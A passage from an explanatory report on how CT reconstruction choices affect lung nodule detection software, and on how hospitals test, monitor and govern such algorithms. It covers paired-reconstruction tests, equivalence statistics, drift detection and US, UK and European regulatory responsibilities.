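The image error measures how much the reconstructed image differs from a full-dose scan, and the task error measures the algorithm's mistakes. During training, software calculates how changes to the image would affect those mistakes and adjusts the reconstruction network to reduce them. In joint training, it adjusts the algorithm at the same time. Alternatively, the developer can freeze an existing algorithm and adjust only the reconstruction network.

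*Task-Adaptive Low-Dose CT Reconstruction* (2025) compares the two approaches on simulated low-dose liver scans. A separate network, trained on full-dose scans, outlined the liver and its tumours in the images from every method. Its Dice score on full-dose images was 0.87.

| Reconstruction | PSNR (dB) | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| FBP | 28.1 | 0.31 |
| BM3D | 34.2 | 0.63 |
| Network trained on image error only | 36.0 | 0.28 |
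| Joint training, α = 0.1 | 30.9 | 0.33 |
| Joint training, α = 0.5 | 31.7 | 0.01 |
| Joint training, α = 0.9 | 22.0 | 0.00 |
| Frozen algorithm, α = 0.1 | 32.2 | 0.63 |
| Frozen algorithm, α = 0.5 | 30.7 | 0.71 |
| Frozen algorithm, α = 0.9 | 31.2 | 0.71 |

The separate algorithm segmented images from the network with the highest PSNR slightly less well than it segmented FBP images. Adding the frozen algorithm to the training more than doubled the Dice score, although the PSNR fell by 4 to 5 dB. BM3D, a conventional denoiser that needs no training, did almost as well as the weakest network trained this way.

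With joint training at α = 0.5, the images had a higher PSNR than FBP images but were useless to the separate algorithm. When both networks change together, the images only have to suit the algorithm trained with them. These scores show that such images may not work with other algorithms, but they don't measure how well the jointly trained pairs worked on their own images.

Freezing the algorithm reduces this risk but does not remove it. The network that guided the reconstruction also scored the results, so the Dice score of 0.71 may not hold for another product. The reconstruction could have learned to produce patterns that this network responds to.

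Joint training does not always help even the algorithm it is designed for. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026) trained networks to recognise stroke on head CT slices with five levels of simulated noise (*Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*). A classifier trained directly on the noisy slices had an average precision of 0.861, where 1 is perfect. A denoiser and classifier trained together reached 0.840, which rose to 0.856 when the training also rewarded sharp lesion edges. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the test set had only 10 patients. Still, the result suggests that developers should first try training on noisy images, which is simpler and leaves the image unchanged for other uses.

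Dependence on a single algorithm is a serious drawback for lung screening. The same scan may go to software for nodules, emphysema and coronary calcium, and each program might need its own jointly trained image. Updating any of these algorithms could also require a new reconstruction network. Radiologists would still need an ordinary series to check the findings, because an image made to suit an algorithm may show something that is not in the patient.

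## Testing the reconstruction and the algorithm together, before use and after changes

A hospital that has chosen a reconstruction for its algorithm still has to check that the two work together on its own scanner and patients. It reads the algorithm's input requirements, scans a phantom, and runs the algorithm on two reconstructions of the same patients' scans. Before anyone sees the results, it sets limits on how much the findings may differ between the two reconstructions. The US regulator reviews reconstruction software and diagnostic algorithms separately, so the hospital may be the first to test its combination.

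### Reading the input requirements

An algorithm's instructions for use specify which scans it accepts, and these limits can be narrow and can change between versions. According to Innolitics, a company that publishes summaries of US clearances, the March 2020 version of the Siemens nodule detector requires a Siemens scanner, a tube voltage of 120 to 140 kV, 40 to 120 mAs (tube current multiplied by time), and slices of 1.0 to 1.25 mm that overlap by at most 25%. The 2021 version, also according to Innolitics, accepts 100 to 140 kV, slices of up to 2.5 mm and scanners from four manufacturers. The lowest-dose scans in the study by Tsuchiya and colleagues, at 80 kV, would fall outside both voltage ranges.

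The requirements also define which nodules the algorithm is meant to find. The Fujifilm detector that Tsuchiya and colleagues tested covers solid nodules of at least 3 mm, and part-solid and ground-glass nodules of at least 5 mm. Testers should report smaller nodules separately, because missing nodules outside the specification should not count against the product.

Images that meet the requirements can still be unsuitable. The Fujifilm detector found nothing on the FBP images at 0.1 mGy, although they had the required lung kernel and slice thickness. The hospital should therefore also ask the manufacturer which reconstructions it used for training and testing, and how the results differed between them. This matters most for software that also describes the nodules it finds. According to Hall, qCT Lung, a Qure.ai product cleared in November 2026, reports each nodule's texture, calcification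 and spiculation. A very sharp kernel made AVIEW mislabel solid nodules as calcified, so buyers of such software should ask for results for each kernel.

### Scanning a phantom

A phantom test can expose a serious fault within hours and puts no patient at risk. A medical physicist scans artificial nodules at the planned dose, reconstructs the scan with the old and the new settings, and runs the algorithm on both. The physicist checks which nodules the algorithm marked, what sizes it reported and, if the software displays it, which region it classified as lung. Siddiki and colleagues' measurement tool can help compare volumes. Repeating the scan after moving the phantom slightly shows how much the results vary by chance.

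Most phantom nodules are smooth spheres of uniform density. Real nodules can have irregular edges or touch a vessel or the chest wall, and the patient's heart moves during the scan. An algorithm may detect the spheres more easily than real nodules, or less easily because they look unlike its training data. A phantom also represents a single body size, so testing on it does not show how well the algorithm performs on the noisier scans of large patients.

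Some standard phantom tests are less like diagnosis. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* offers software for testing IR, DLR and denoising products on a cylindrical phantom. The software uses a model observer, in this case a Hotelling observer that works through a few filters, to detect faint targets at known locations. This can reveal a loss of contrast, but a nodule detector has to search the whole lung for nodules at unknown locations.

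The small number of nodules is another limit. If an algorithm detects a certain type of nodule in 12 out of 12 attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, because an algorithm with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The uncertainty is greater if the 12 attempts are repeated scans of a few nodules. A phantom test can therefore justify rejecting a reconstruction but is not enough to approve one.

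### Comparing reconstructions of the same patients

The most informative test uses paired reconstructions of scans from the hospital's own patients. For a few weeks, the technologist adds the new series to the screening protocol. The algorithm in clinical use still receives the old series, while a test copy of the algorithm, not connected to patients' records, receives both. Both series come from the same scan, so patients receive no extra radiation.

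Collecting enough nodules takes time. Mao and colleagues found a nodule that could determine follow-up in 111 of 300 consecutive screening participants. At that rate, a hospital would need to scan about 540 people to collect 200 such nodules, counting one per person.

The next step is to match the algorithm's marks across the two reconstructions. Soliman counted two marks as the same nodule if they lay within 5 mm of each other and each was the other's nearest match. A radiologist should then judge every unmatched mark without knowing which reconstruction it came from. Otherwise, the hospital could mistake extra false positives for better detection. Radiologists also need to search the scans themselves, because comparing the two sets of marks cannot reveal a nodule that the algorithm missed on both reconstructions.

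The average size difference is a poor summary of the measurements because increases and decreases cancel out. Soliman found that changing the kernel moved follow-up recommendations in both directions. If nine people move to a higher category and eight to a lower one, the average hardly changes, yet 17 people get different follow-up. The hospital should count the moves in each direction and look at the spread of the size differences.

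For nodule types, the hospital should tabulate how often each label changed into each other label. In the study by Mao and colleagues, a test of detection alone would have missed most of the harm from the very sharp kernel. For risk scores, the hospital should count how many people cross its cut-off.

Paired reconstructions have the same dose, so comparing them does not show the effect of also lowering the dose. A hospital can simulate the lower dose by adding noise to the raw data, then check the simulation against phantom scans at both doses.

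Testing a new kernel on real reconstructions is more reliable than simulating it by filtering finished images. The simulation can overstate the change in nodule size and understate the change in texture, as Soliman's did. A hospital relying on one could therefore reject a kernel that is safe for measurement, or accept one that causes errors in software that depends on texture.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

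Suppose a hospital tests its detector on 200 confirmed nodules and decides in advance to accept the new reconstruction only if it lowers sensitivity by less than five percentage points.

| | Found on new | Missed on new |
|---|---|---|
| Found on old | 170 | 11 |
| Missed on old | 5 | 14 |

The detector finds 181 nodules (90.5%) on the old reconstruction and 175 (87.5%) on the new one, a loss of three points. The exact McNemar test uses only the 16 nodules found on one reconstruction but not the other. If neither reconstruction were better, each of these nodules would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 is

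p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + … + C(16,5)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 6,885 / 65,536 = 0.21

where C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 16 nodules. By the usual limit of 0.05, the difference is not significant. However, the test asks whether the data rule out equal performance, and the hospital needs to know whether they rule out an unacceptable loss.

The confidence interval answers that question. With b = 11, c = 5 and n = 200, the standard error of the loss is

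√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(16 − 36/200) / 200 = 0.0199

or about two percentage points. The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.99, which runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points. The data are therefore compatible with a gain of about one point and with a loss of about seven. Since the upper end is above five, the new reconstruction has not met the margin.

A small test makes it easier to overlook a large loss in detection. If a hospital tests 20 nodules, and with the new reconstruction the detector misses five that it found before and finds no new ones, the exact test gives p = 0.06. The report could then truthfully state that there was no significant difference, even though the detector lost a quarter of the nodules.

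A large test can produce the opposite combination. With 760 nodules and the same percentages, about 42 would be found only on the old reconstruction and 19 only on the new one. The p-value would be about 0.005, but the upper end of the interval would be just under five points, so the new reconstruction would meet the margin despite a statistically significant loss.

Before it starts, the hospital can estimate how many nodules it needs. If the two reconstructions are equally good and disagree on 8% of nodules, as in the example, about 250 nodules give an 80% chance of meeting a five-point margin. If the new reconstruction is slightly worse, the hospital needs more.

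These calculations treat the nodules as independent, but nodules from the same patient share noise and anatomy. A patient-clustered bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole patients at random, with replacement, and recalculating the loss thousands of times. Soliman used this method for the rates at which nodules changed size category.

The margin should depend on nodule size. A loss of five percentage points across 200 nodules means ten more missed nodules, which may be acceptable if they measure 3 mm but not if they measure 12 mm. Separate margins for larger nodules help, but there may be too few such nodules to test. If the algorithm misses none of 60 solid nodules of 8 mm or more, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. A radiologist should therefore review every lost nodule that would have changed a patient's follow-up, even if the average loss is within the margin. If the test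 fails, the hospital can keep running the algorithm on images reconstructed the old way.

### What should trigger a new test

A passed test applies only to the scanner software, reconstruction settings and algorithm version that the hospital tested. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) shows how much one update can matter in mammography. The study tested a commercial breast cancer algorithm on 55,916 screening examinations from a Scottish service. The images came from five X-ray units of the same model, four of which received a software upgrade at different times during the study, while the algorithm stayed the same.

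At a threshold chosen for the site, the algorithm recalled 8 to 13% of women per month before the software upgrade and 24 to 39% after it. The first human reader's monthly recall rate was 4 to 7% before and 3 to 8% after, so the service would not have detected the algorithm's problem from the radiologists' results. The image headers (text fields stored with each image) showed that the jump on each unit coincided with its upgrade. The manufacturer then set separate thresholds of 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new. With these thresholds, the algorithm recalled 13% of women in the test group and detected 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

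Mammography is a different technique, so the size of the effect does not apply to chest CT. But lung cancer risk models and malignancy software also use fixed cut-offs, and a change in the images can shift their scores in the same way.

An update to the algorithm can matter as much as one to the scanner. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (Royal College of Radiologists, UK, 2026) describes an audit of a lung nodule measurement tool after an update. The old and new versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to alter follow-up. The College does not name the product or report which version was more accurate. Some of the differences in count probably involved tiny nodules, so the differences in size are more worrying.

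The best comparison depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to compare | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithm version | Both versions on the same images | Stored images |
| New kernel or DLR strength | The algorithm on both reconstructions | Raw data |
| Scanner software update | The same scans reconstructed before and after | Raw data saved before the update |
| New scanner or lower dose | Phantom scans, then patients scanned before and after | Two groups of patients |

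A change in DLR strength is the easiest to overlook. According to Innolitics, users of GE's TrueFidelity choose a low, medium or high setting. A radiologist who wants smoother images can therefore ask for a higher setting without anyone installing new software. The hospital needs a rule that whoever edits a scan protocol must first tell the people responsible for the algorithm.

A scanner software update needs preparation because the old reconstruction may be unavailable afterwards. The physicist can save the raw data from scans of a phantom and some patients, then reconstruct it both before and after the update. If the scanner cannot reload saved raw data, new phantom scans are the next best option.

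Comparing separate groups of patients takes more data than comparing pairs, and the groups may differ in other ways. If the 90.5% and 87.5% in the example had come from two separate groups of 200 nodules each, the interval for the loss would run from about −3 to 9 points.

### Recognising a change nobody announced

Some changes to the images the algorithm receives go unreported, and the image header may not show them. Soliman tested whether software could recognise the reconstruction from the pixels, using four simple features of small tissue patches: noise level, edge sharpness, the ratio of fine to coarse detail and the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Together, these features distinguished reconstructions with an AUC of about 0.95 on patient scans and 0.995 on a phantom.

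In the phantom images, the kernel field was "STANDARD" for both FBP and ASIR, so it could not distinguish them. The pixel features separated FBP from ASIR with an AUC of 0.91 at 30% strength, 0.98 at 50% and 0.99 at 70%. The patient result is weaker evidence against header labels, because the two kernels compared, one soft and one very sharp, have different names. Soliman tested only the kernel field, and other fields may record the iterative setting.

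An AUC of 0.95 is too low for judging individual scans. If the feature scores of changed and unchanged scans follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that falsely flags 5% of unchanged scans catches about 75% of changed ones. But an accidental protocol change affects every scan, and averaging the scores of ten scans reduces random variation by a factor of about three. The method should therefore work better as a daily check on the scanner than as a check on each patient. Soliman has not yet shown that the four pixel features work across manufacturers.

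A hospital can also monitor the algorithm's output without knowing which findings are correct. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become noticeable. For a rise in the number of marks per scan, the rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − target − k)

where xₜ is the average on day t and k is the deviation that the hospital tolerates. Suppose a detector normally places three marks per scan and k is 0.5. If a new kernel raises the average to four, S grows by 0.5 a day and passes an alarm level of 2 on the fifth day.

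The hospital should track nodule types and risk scores in the same way. AVIEW's failure on very sharp images would have been hard to detect from the number of marks, but the share of nodules labelled calcified would have jumped. Output monitoring cannot replace the paired test, because it misses a change that swaps true findings for an equal number of false ones.

### What the US regulator tests

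In the United States, the FDA usually clears both kinds of software through its 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For reconstruction software, that mainly means showing that the images are at least as good.

GE's deep learning reconstruction received clearance in April 2019. According to Innolitics, GE reconstructed the raw data of 60 past cases with both ASIR-V and the new software, and nine radiologists evaluated the images. For another clearance, summarised in Innolitics' *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, GE relied on bench tests alone. It compared noise, sharpness, HU accuracy, artefacts and the visibility of low-contrast objects, and checked performance with a lung screening protocol. The listed measures all describe the image rather than the output of a diagnostic algorithm.

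According to Innolitics, United Imaging also used paired reconstructions to test its Deep Recon software, reconstructing the same raw data with Deep Recon and FBP. It also measured image quality on phantoms and collected quality ratings from readers. Deep Recon was trained on two scanner models, which Innolitics lists as the uCT 760 and uCT 780, and may be used only with those two. Philips ran no new trial when it sought clearance to market its CT scanners for lung screening. It relied on published studies, including the US National Lung Screening Trial, according to Innolitics' *Philips Multislice CT System with Low Dose CT Lung Cancer*. The clearance covers FBP and two iterative methods, iDose4 and IMR, neither of which was on the market when that trial took place.

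Manufacturers of diagnostic algorithms test the algorithms' findings instead of images. In a letter of 27 May 2026, the FDA (2026) informed Fujifilm of its decision on Synapse Lung Nodule AI, a class II (moderate-risk) device. Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* reports that fifteen thoracic radiologists read 300 scans, 100 of them with nodules, and that their AUC rose from 0.768 without the software to 0.835 with it. On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 78.3% and placed 0.76 false marks per scan. These averages over the study's scans do not show how the software would perform with a given hospital's kernel or DLR strength.

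The evidence can also be narrower than a reader study. For the 2020 version of its detector, Siemens compared the new neural network with the previous software in bench tests. The new version was more sensitive and placed fewer false marks, but the tests did not show how either version responds to a different reconstruction.

None of the tests described for these clearances pairs a particular reconstruction with a particular diagnostic algorithm. Testing every pair would be impractical, because four scanner manufacturers with three reconstruction methods, three strengths and two kernels each would give 72 combinations for one algorithm, even without varying dose or slice thickness. A manufacturer could still test the extremes, such as filtered back projection with a sharp kernel and the strongest deep learning reconstruction with a soft one, and publish the results.

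### What hospitals are responsible for

In May 2026, the council of the American College of Radiology (2026) approved a national practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The text put to the vote, *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends that each practice test an algorithm on local data and agree in advance on what counts as acceptable performance. It also recommends using test images from a range of scanners and protocols, including, where relevant, ultra-low-dose scans and images that AI has processed.

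The practice parameter excludes AI used for reconstruction, but not the effect of reconstruction on diagnostic algorithms. It assigns medical physicists to assess how protocol and hardware changes affect an algorithm's reliability. It also advises including AI-processed images in testing, but it defines postprocessing as a step after reconstruction, so this advice clearly covers image-domain denoising but may not cover DLR. A hospital that uses DLR should still include DLR images, because its algorithm will receive them.

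The work falls to several people:

- A governance group that includes at least one radiologist selects algorithms, oversees testing and decides when to withdraw one.
- Physicists check the images, and informatics staff make sure that the right series reaches the algorithm.
- The manufacturer supplies the instructions for use and should tell customers about a new version before installing it.
- The practice and its radiologists remain responsible for the patient's care, including legally.

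The practice should also keep an inventory of its algorithms, with their versions, routing rules and test results. After deployment, it should monitor accuracy and drift (a gradual decline in performance) and decide who may switch an algorithm off. The practice parameter sets no numerical limits, does not require paired reconstructions and is not a legal standard of care. Practices that follow such steps can earn a voluntary designation from the College, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the College's council may approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027.

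The American College of Radiology runs a monitoring registry called Assess-AI. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit the algorithm's results, details of the scan and the patient, and the text of the radiology report with names removed. A language model extracts the findings from the report, and the registry calculates how often these match the algorithm's results. Hospitals can compare their figures with those of similar sites.

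The registry has limited value for lung screening so far. The uses the College listed in May 2026 include bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lung and collapsed lungs, but not lung nodules. Agreement with the report is also an imperfect measure, because it doesn't reveal nodules that both the radiologist and the algorithm overlooked. Seeing the algorithm's marks may also make a radiologist more likely to report the same nodules.

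Assess-AI also collects information on equipment, protocols and software versions, so Soliman partly overstates the case in arguing that a registry of this kind can show that performance has changed but not whether the images or the patients caused it. These records would probably have revealed the cause in the mammography study, but they would not reveal a new reconstruction setting that leaves the recorded fields unchanged.

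In Europe, too, approval does not replace local testing. The breast cancer algorithm in the Scottish study had a CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with the applicable European Union rules. Yet at the manufacturer's original threshold it flagged 48% of the women for recall, because no one had calibrated it for that model of X-ray unit.

In the United Kingdom, manufacturers must monitor their products after sale, while hospital departments are responsible for local monitoring, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. The College advises departments to ask suppliers whether they retest an algorithm when a hospital installs new scanners or image-processing updates. Since October 2024, the law has required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must list the company, product, current version and years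 of installation. It does not have to include the reconstruction method, strength, kernel or slice thickness, so a hospital should add these for each algorithm, along with the date of the last paired test.
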